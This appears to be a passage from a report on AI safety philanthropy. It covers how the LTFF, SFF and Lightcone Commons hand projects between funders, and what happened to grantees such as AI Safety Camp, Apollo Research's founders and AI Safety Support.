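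SFF comes closest to filling the gap. Its main 2026 round recommended $63.13 million across 115 grants, and Dustin Moskovitz joined Jaan Tallinn as a second funder. Moskovitz's money can therefore reach organisations that Coefficient Giving's staff have no time to examine. But the round still depended on only two donors.

BlueDot has also begun offering its seed grantees introductions to later funders, including Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors. The LTFF never did this systematically. An introduction makes a larger funder more likely to notice a project, but the funder still has to find time to evaluate it.

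Grantmakers are still short of time. In the comments on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, the writer Scott Alexander named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million well, among them METR and Apollo Research, which test AI models, and MATS, which trains safety researchers. He did not understand why they still needed money when Coefficient Giving had so much to give. Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote the post, offered several possible reasons without saying which applied to any of the five. A good organisation might want more varied funders, and money from outside Coefficient Giving was scarcer. Extra spending might be useful but fall below Coefficient Giving's standard. An organisation might also have found new uses for money soon after its last grant, or be waiting in a queue that staff did not have time to get through.

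Another reader pointed out that Coefficient Giving had funded almost all of the five, mostly within the previous year. They had already graduated in the LTFF's sense but were struggling to grow further. Only one of Muehlhauser's four reasons is a judgement about the value of the extra work. Two stem from a staff shortage, and the fourth, the wish for more varied funders, relates to Gooen's question about who should pay the other half.

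Some organisations have solved this problem. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, obtained commitments of over $30 million in 2025 from funders including Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and SFF. This shows that several large funders will support the same group, but FAR.AI is far too large to fall into the gap Habryka described.

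Smaller projects are still short of money. *We're building grantmaking.ai public funding infrastructure*, an announcement from April 2026, argued that established funders are best suited to larger grants and to people they already know. Outsiders, it said, cannot tell whether a project is fully funded or needs $30,000 to last another quarter. The founders of grantmaking.ai were promoting a new database to solve this problem, but their first funding round gives their claim some support. By Manifund's count, the round received 581 applications, reviewers endorsed 91 of them, and the $1 million available funded 33 projects. At least 58 endorsed projects therefore received nothing from the round.

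### How Lightcone Commons changes the handover

Habryka's new platform lets small and large funders consider the same pool of applications at the same time, instead of one after the other. His launch post, *Lightcone Commons* (2026), invites anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year to take part. The amounts from the first round's tentative funders ranged from about $100,000 to Tallinn's $10 million. Each funder can read all the applications and almost all the evaluations before committing money, so they can often check whether someone has already examined a project.

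The rule for sharing costs also makes it cheaper for a small funder to support a larger project. Suppose a fund with $2 million would give an organisation up to $150,000, and a donor with $8 million would give the same organisation up to $100,000. They split the first $100,000 in proportion to their budgets, so the donor pays $80,000 and the fund pays $20,000. The fund then pays the last $50,000 alone. The organisation gets $150,000, of which the fund pays $70,000.

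For urgent cases, a funder on Lightcone Commons can give chosen people a budget to make grants immediately. If one of them gives a project $10,000, the first $10,000 that the project wins in the next round goes back into that person's budget. These terms are standard there, whereas the LTFF negotiated similar ones specifically for David Krueger's grant in 2021.

Lightcone Commons does less to ensure that someone evaluates each project carefully. Its staff read and rate every application, but evaluators can ignore any they like. In SFF's process, as Habryka understood it, at least one evaluator investigated each application. Evaluators on Lightcone Commons also earn 2% of the money they direct, so someone directing $2 million would normally earn $40,000 whether it went to four organisations or fifty, even though fifty take much longer to investigate. Zvi Mowshowitz, one of the evaluators,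 writing as thezvi in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, thought that people could game the system somewhat, but only in ways that others would notice. That may deter cheating, but it wouldn't necessarily deter evaluators from simply preferring larger grants.

In its closing announcement, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) set aside about $2.8 million of its remaining money for existing applicants and other projects within its remit, mainly through the platform's first round, and about $0.9 million to start the Transformative AI Fund. Habryka was an LTFF manager, the platform's founder and one of its evaluators, so Lightcone agreed to waive its fees on the LTFF's contribution. A reader welcomed the waiver but thought the more important conflict of interest was in choosing who received grants, since in such a small field many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing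 them.

Lightcone Commons had published no list of grants by 1 November 2026, although Manifund said it expected the first round to distribute about $45 million, roughly twice the original estimate. Manifold Markets, a prediction market company, said that funders on the platform had together decided to give it $275,000. This is slightly less than Open Philanthropy's usual minimum in 2020, and mid-stage projects struggled to raise amounts of this size.

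Habryka hopes to hold a round every month, which would spare applicants a long wait. But funders can join or leave at any time and commit only to the round in progress. An organisation with four salaries to pay would have to persuade them again the following year.

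## What happened to people and projects after their first grants

In Habryka's pipeline, a successful project moves on to a larger philanthropic funder. Roam Research, a note-taking software company and one of the LTFF's clearest early successes, moved on to investors instead. The fund decided to stop after making Roam more than one grant, and Habryka explained in the discussion of the November 2019 grants that the company could very likely raise venture capital. A few days earlier, Roam had told him that it had closed its seed round, partly because the LTFF's grant had given it enough runway and security.

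Roam is weak evidence about how projects move from one philanthropic funder to another, because it could offer investors a profit and most LTFF projects could not. Habryka expected to support purely charitable projects for longer. Gooen, who had worked on an estimation tool called Guesstimate, was uneasy about the outcome. Venture investors want a very large number of users, and trying to attract that many can make a tool much less useful to the people the grant was meant to help.

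### From a camp to Apollo Research

The AI testing group Apollo Research is connected to the fund through AI Safety Camp, which the LTFF gave $85,000 in spring 2021 to run a virtual and a physical camp. Lucius Bushnaq, who later worked at Apollo, got into the field at the sixth camp, in 2022. In comments on *Funding case AI Safety Camp 10*, a December 2023 fundraising post by the camp's organisers, Linda Linsefors and Remmelt Ellen, Bushnaq wrote that the LTFF gave the camp project a follow-up grant of about $125,000 and that more grants came later. Apollo's research on the inner workings of AI models is still somewhat connected to ideas that Bushnaq developed at the camp.

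Marius Hobbhahn, another camp alumnus, received an LTFF research grant in 2022 and co-founded Apollo the following year. The organisers eventually found six alumni working there, including both co-founders.

The LTFF paid for a camp and then for several people's research, and some of those people started Apollo. This is the kind of result a seed funder hopes for, but a list of LTFF projects that later won Open Philanthropy grants could easily leave it out, because no single project passed from the LTFF to a larger funder.

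### Second grants

Robert Miles, who makes videos explaining AI safety, got his first grant from the Long-Term Future Fund in April 2019 and a second in late 2020. Joe Collman, whom the fund first supported in November 2019, also got a renewal in the 2020 round. In the fund's question session that December, a reader worried that such renewals were rare, and that grantees who could not rely on further money might go back to safer jobs in universities or established organisations.

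Gleave replied that most grants were never meant to be renewed, because they paid for a change of field or a single project. The fund would renew a grant if the person was making strong progress and working independently was still their best option. It set a higher bar for renewals because it accepted that some first grants would fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one first grant in five leads to work excellent enough to justify the cost of all five. A year later the fund has a fair idea which grant succeeded, and renewing the other four would achieve very little. Renewals should therefore be rare if the policy is working, but they would also be rare if the fund gave up on good people too early.

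The managers disagreed about how long people should work alone. Gleave wanted a convincing reason why no organisation would suit the applicant. Some colleagues worried more about bad incentives inside organisations, especially universities, and were more willing to fund independent research. A reader pointed out that the founders of the existing safety organisations had started without safety mentors. Another suggested applying to academic funders through virtual institutes, which can administer grants for independent researchers, but admitted this would be hard without a doctorate or publications.

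The policy looks harsher from the grantee's side. In *Uncommon career advice*, JJ Hepburn describes someone who got a year's funding for a project, applied for another year and was rejected. Hepburn compared this to a job where nobody ever meets the employee, and said it felt closer to "I got fired by someone I have never met".

According to EA Funds, a renewal in the May 2021 round gave an anonymous doctoral student at Oxford $41,869 for the third and fourth years of a degree, to spend on things like office equipment and a cleaner. Gleave guessed that $20,000 a year would buy between two and eight extra hours of productive work a week, or $50 to $200 per extra hour. He would be very excited to pay $50 an hour for a typical junior safety researcher's time and would lean against paying $200, though he was willing to pay somewhat more for people already in the field.

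### Trainees looking for jobs

The MATS programme pairs newcomers with experienced mentors for a research project, and participants were usually expected to get a job afterwards. In the 2024 case for funding the Long-Term Future Fund, Zhang wrote that more than two-thirds of each cohort usually applied to the fund, and that many or most of their applications were competitive. A grant let them continue their research and build a record while they applied for jobs.

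MATS applicants also added to the fund's money problems in 2023. A reader in the discussion hosted by Zhang quoted the fund's explanation that these applications were urgent and better than usual. As MATS trained more people, the LTFF had more good candidates but no more money to give them. Bergal thought Open Philanthropy might fund some of them.

Zhang expected the LTFF to support fewer beginners in future and to look for people changing field in mid-career and people with some training who could already do useful research. Zhang also admitted that the experience of being a grantee was often "quite poor", and thought trainees would probably gain a lot from more mentoring and from working within an organisation. Gleave had made the same argument for organisations in 2020, while supporting grants for people who were a few years short of what employers wanted.

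### AI Safety Camp's search for money

The camp that helped produce Apollo's founders struggled to pay its own staff. It had received grants funded by FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022, and after the collapse it froze $255,000 in case it had to return the money. In June 2023 the organisers froze a year of salary for three staff, and their operations coordinator left. Linsefors and Remmelt ran the ninth camp as volunteers. They still had $99,000 from SFF but could spend it only on participants' stipends.

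In January 2024, *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* (Remmelt and Linsefors, 2024) warned that the organisers' savings had run out and that they would not run a tenth camp without funding. The ninth had 130 participants working on 26 projects. The organisers estimated that the next camp would cost $58,000 in its barest form and $313,000 in its normal one. The frozen money would have paid for four of the barest camps. A private donor, Bushnaq, had given €5,000, and others had offered $7,000, refundable unless the camp raised another $21,000.

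By the organisers' account, the same person, Habryka, had evaluated AI Safety Camp for both the LTFF and SFF. He was busy, and guessed that he was not very interested in most of its projects. Habryka gave a fuller explanation in the comments on *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*. He had mostly judged the research leads and the teams they had recruited, and only a small fraction excited him. He considered funding only those, but recommended against a grant. He still felt good about the LTFF's earlier grants to the camp, but he thought the research leads had become markedly worse and did not want to rely on the results of past camps.

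Early grants are supposed to give a project a record that later funders can judge, but the camp's record of eight editions and 251 participants counted for little once Habryka thought the programme had changed. SFF and the LTFF were also less independent of each other than they looked, because the same person could evaluate a project's applications to both.

Linsefors replied to critics that the camp's lower bar was deliberate, because selective programmes like MATS inevitably miss some good people. She added that some camp participants later get into MATS. The research leads wrote a project plan, worked on the project themselves and got extra help with it; they were not meant to be senior mentors. Bushnaq had looked only briefly at the new projects but thought they seemed no worse on average than those of 2022. Habryka had looked more closely, but he was judging plans and people before there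 were any results.

The organisers gave several reasons why Open Philanthropy had not funded them. Its programmes didn't fit the camp, and in early 2023 it had turned down a short application to replace the FTX money. They had heard that another organisation had to choose research topics that Open Philanthropy's staff liked, and they were unwilling to do this. Remmelt had also publicly criticised Open Philanthropy for supporting AI companies, and suspected that this had not helped. The head of the Open Philanthropy team that evaluated the camp later said that its leaders' involvement in protests, a popular explanation, had played no part in the decision, but did not give the reason for it.

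The camp survived. It raised just enough for a budget version of the tenth edition, and Remmelt (2025) appealed for funding for the next one in *We don't want to post again*. Linsefors calculated that, if fully funded, that edition would have spent about 76% of its budget on stipends. In a later appeal, AI Safety Camp offered donors a one-for-one match from SFF until 31 March 2026, with up to $90,000 still available. Nearly five years after the LTFF's $85,000 grant, the camp was getting help from SFF, one of the larger funders in Habryka's pipeline, but it had to find other donors to unlock the match.

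### AI Safety Support and the cost of waiting

Hepburn had run AI Safety Support, which coached newcomers, published a newsletter and administered grants for other projects. It had received money from the LTFF and SFF. Commenting on EA Funds' separation from Open Philanthropy in August 2023, Hepburn wrote that experience with EA Funds was "a significant part" of the decision to close AI Safety Support. EA Funds replied that it was sorry about Hepburn's negative experience and invited feedback.

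Hepburn explained in the comments on AI Safety Support's closing announcement that the organisation had run out of money while waiting for the LTFF to decide. A few weeks before the announcement, Hepburn had spoken to a donor who could have funded it for a whole year. The donor hesitated because the LTFF had not decided, and assumed that the fund had plenty of money and must have some concern about the project. The charity behind AI Safety Support went on supporting other projects.

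A few days after the announcement, Hepburn learned that the LTFF had delayed because it was short of money. Hepburn wrote that the fund would already have rejected the application if it had been below the normal standard. The delay was therefore mildly good news about AI Safety Support, but the donor had taken it as bad news. Zhang's warnings about adverse selection give donors a reason to ask why another funder has held back, but the LTFF had not told even the applicant. If it had explained the delay, the donor might have funded AI Safety Support and saved the LTFF the cost of a grant.

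Besides having money problems, Hepburn was burnt out, and by the end would not have wanted to apply again even if the grant had come through.

Other applicants were in the same position as AI Safety Support. In September 2023 Zhang put the median response time at about a month and the mean at about two months, and called this "obviously very bad". If half the applicants heard within a month, the other half must have waited at least three months on average. EA Funds' website still promised an answer within eight weeks. Zhang explained that the fund was holding applications that would have met its old standard but not its new one, while it hoped for more donations or approached other funders. Zhang was also putting fundraising ahead of replying to applicants.

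One reader said the fund could not "get it together on a basic level". Zhang agreed, and had often felt the same way as a manager. Zhang thought missing one deadline made it much easier to miss the next. Parikh found the criticism unfair. From January 2022 to April 2023, the fund had evaluated more than 1,000 applications with mostly part-time staff and a median response time of 29 days. He had also heard similar complaints about Open Philanthropy, SFF and Longview. Another reader, who had raised money for ordinary charities, guessed that most foundations take three to six months.

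Parikh had a reasonable case on speed, but Hepburn complained mainly about uncertainty. In *Uncommon career advice*, Hepburn argued that it is better to expect an answer in 90 days and get it in 85 than to expect it in 30 and wait 35. Applicants can plan around a firm date. Without one, Hepburn lost sleep over when it would be polite to send another email. Hepburn wanted fixed rounds, each with its own budget and a deadline the fund could easily meet. A fund manager objected that many of the most valuable grants need very quick decisions, and that some applications take far longer to evaluate than others.

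Parikh and Zhang agreed that the fund should give applicants more accurate expectations, but doubted that doing so would have raised its impact by more than 10%. They may have been underestimating the benefit. After AI Safety Support closed, some people told Hepburn that they had received funding more than once and then given up their projects, or left the field, because they did not want to apply again. A fund would not notice these people if it looked only at its applications.

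### How much the outcomes can tell

Hepburn heard from people with bad experiences partly because Hepburn had complained in public. Apollo is easy to trace because successful organisations attract attention and their staff can say how they got started. Neither kind of case gives a good idea of what happened to a typical grantee, and Hepburn noted that "It's no one's job to collect all of the counter cases."

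Zhang's evidence on careers has a similar weakness. In the 2024 case for the Long-Term Future Fund, Zhang believed that many people now doing useful work owed much of their start to the fund. Readers could check this by searching for the names of junior people they respected together with the LTFF's. This would find Bushnaq but miss someone who spent a year on an upskilling grant and then left the field. A fairer test would start with everyone who received a grant, though it would still have gaps because some grantees are anonymous. Between May 2023 and March 2024 the fund paid 141 grants, and Zhang, Parikh and colleagues report that 25 grantees asked it to withhold their names.

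AI Safety Camp credits its alumni with founding 10 organisations and getting 43 jobs in AI safety. The first nine camps had about 381 participants, or roughly nine for every job, though the organisers may not know about every job. Arb Research, which the camp hired to assess it, made a preliminary estimate of one new safety researcher for every $12,000 to $30,000 of funding. At that rate, the LTFF's $85,000 would have produced between three and seven researchers. An alumnus of the 2021–22 camp thought the camp had less impact than MATS but was probably about 50 times cheaper.

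These estimates have important uncertainties. One of Arb's staff had taken part in early camps, although its main evaluator had no connection with them. A critic argued that the number of researchers is a poor measure if a few of them do most of the valuable work, and Linsefors accepted that this mattered. In the discussion of *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, Linsefors said the camp had some very successful alumni but was less certain how many would have succeeded without it.

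Bushnaq thought there was a good chance of never having entered the field without the camp. This testimony is useful because Bushnaq knows the circumstances well, but even Bushnaq can only guess what would have happened otherwise. Gleave was more doubtful about some of the LTFF's own grants. In the May 2021 report from EA Funds, he wrote that its grants for doctorates had probably most often helped people start sooner without changing their long-run careers. Counting the jobs these people later found would give the LTFF credit for careers they would mostly have had anyway.
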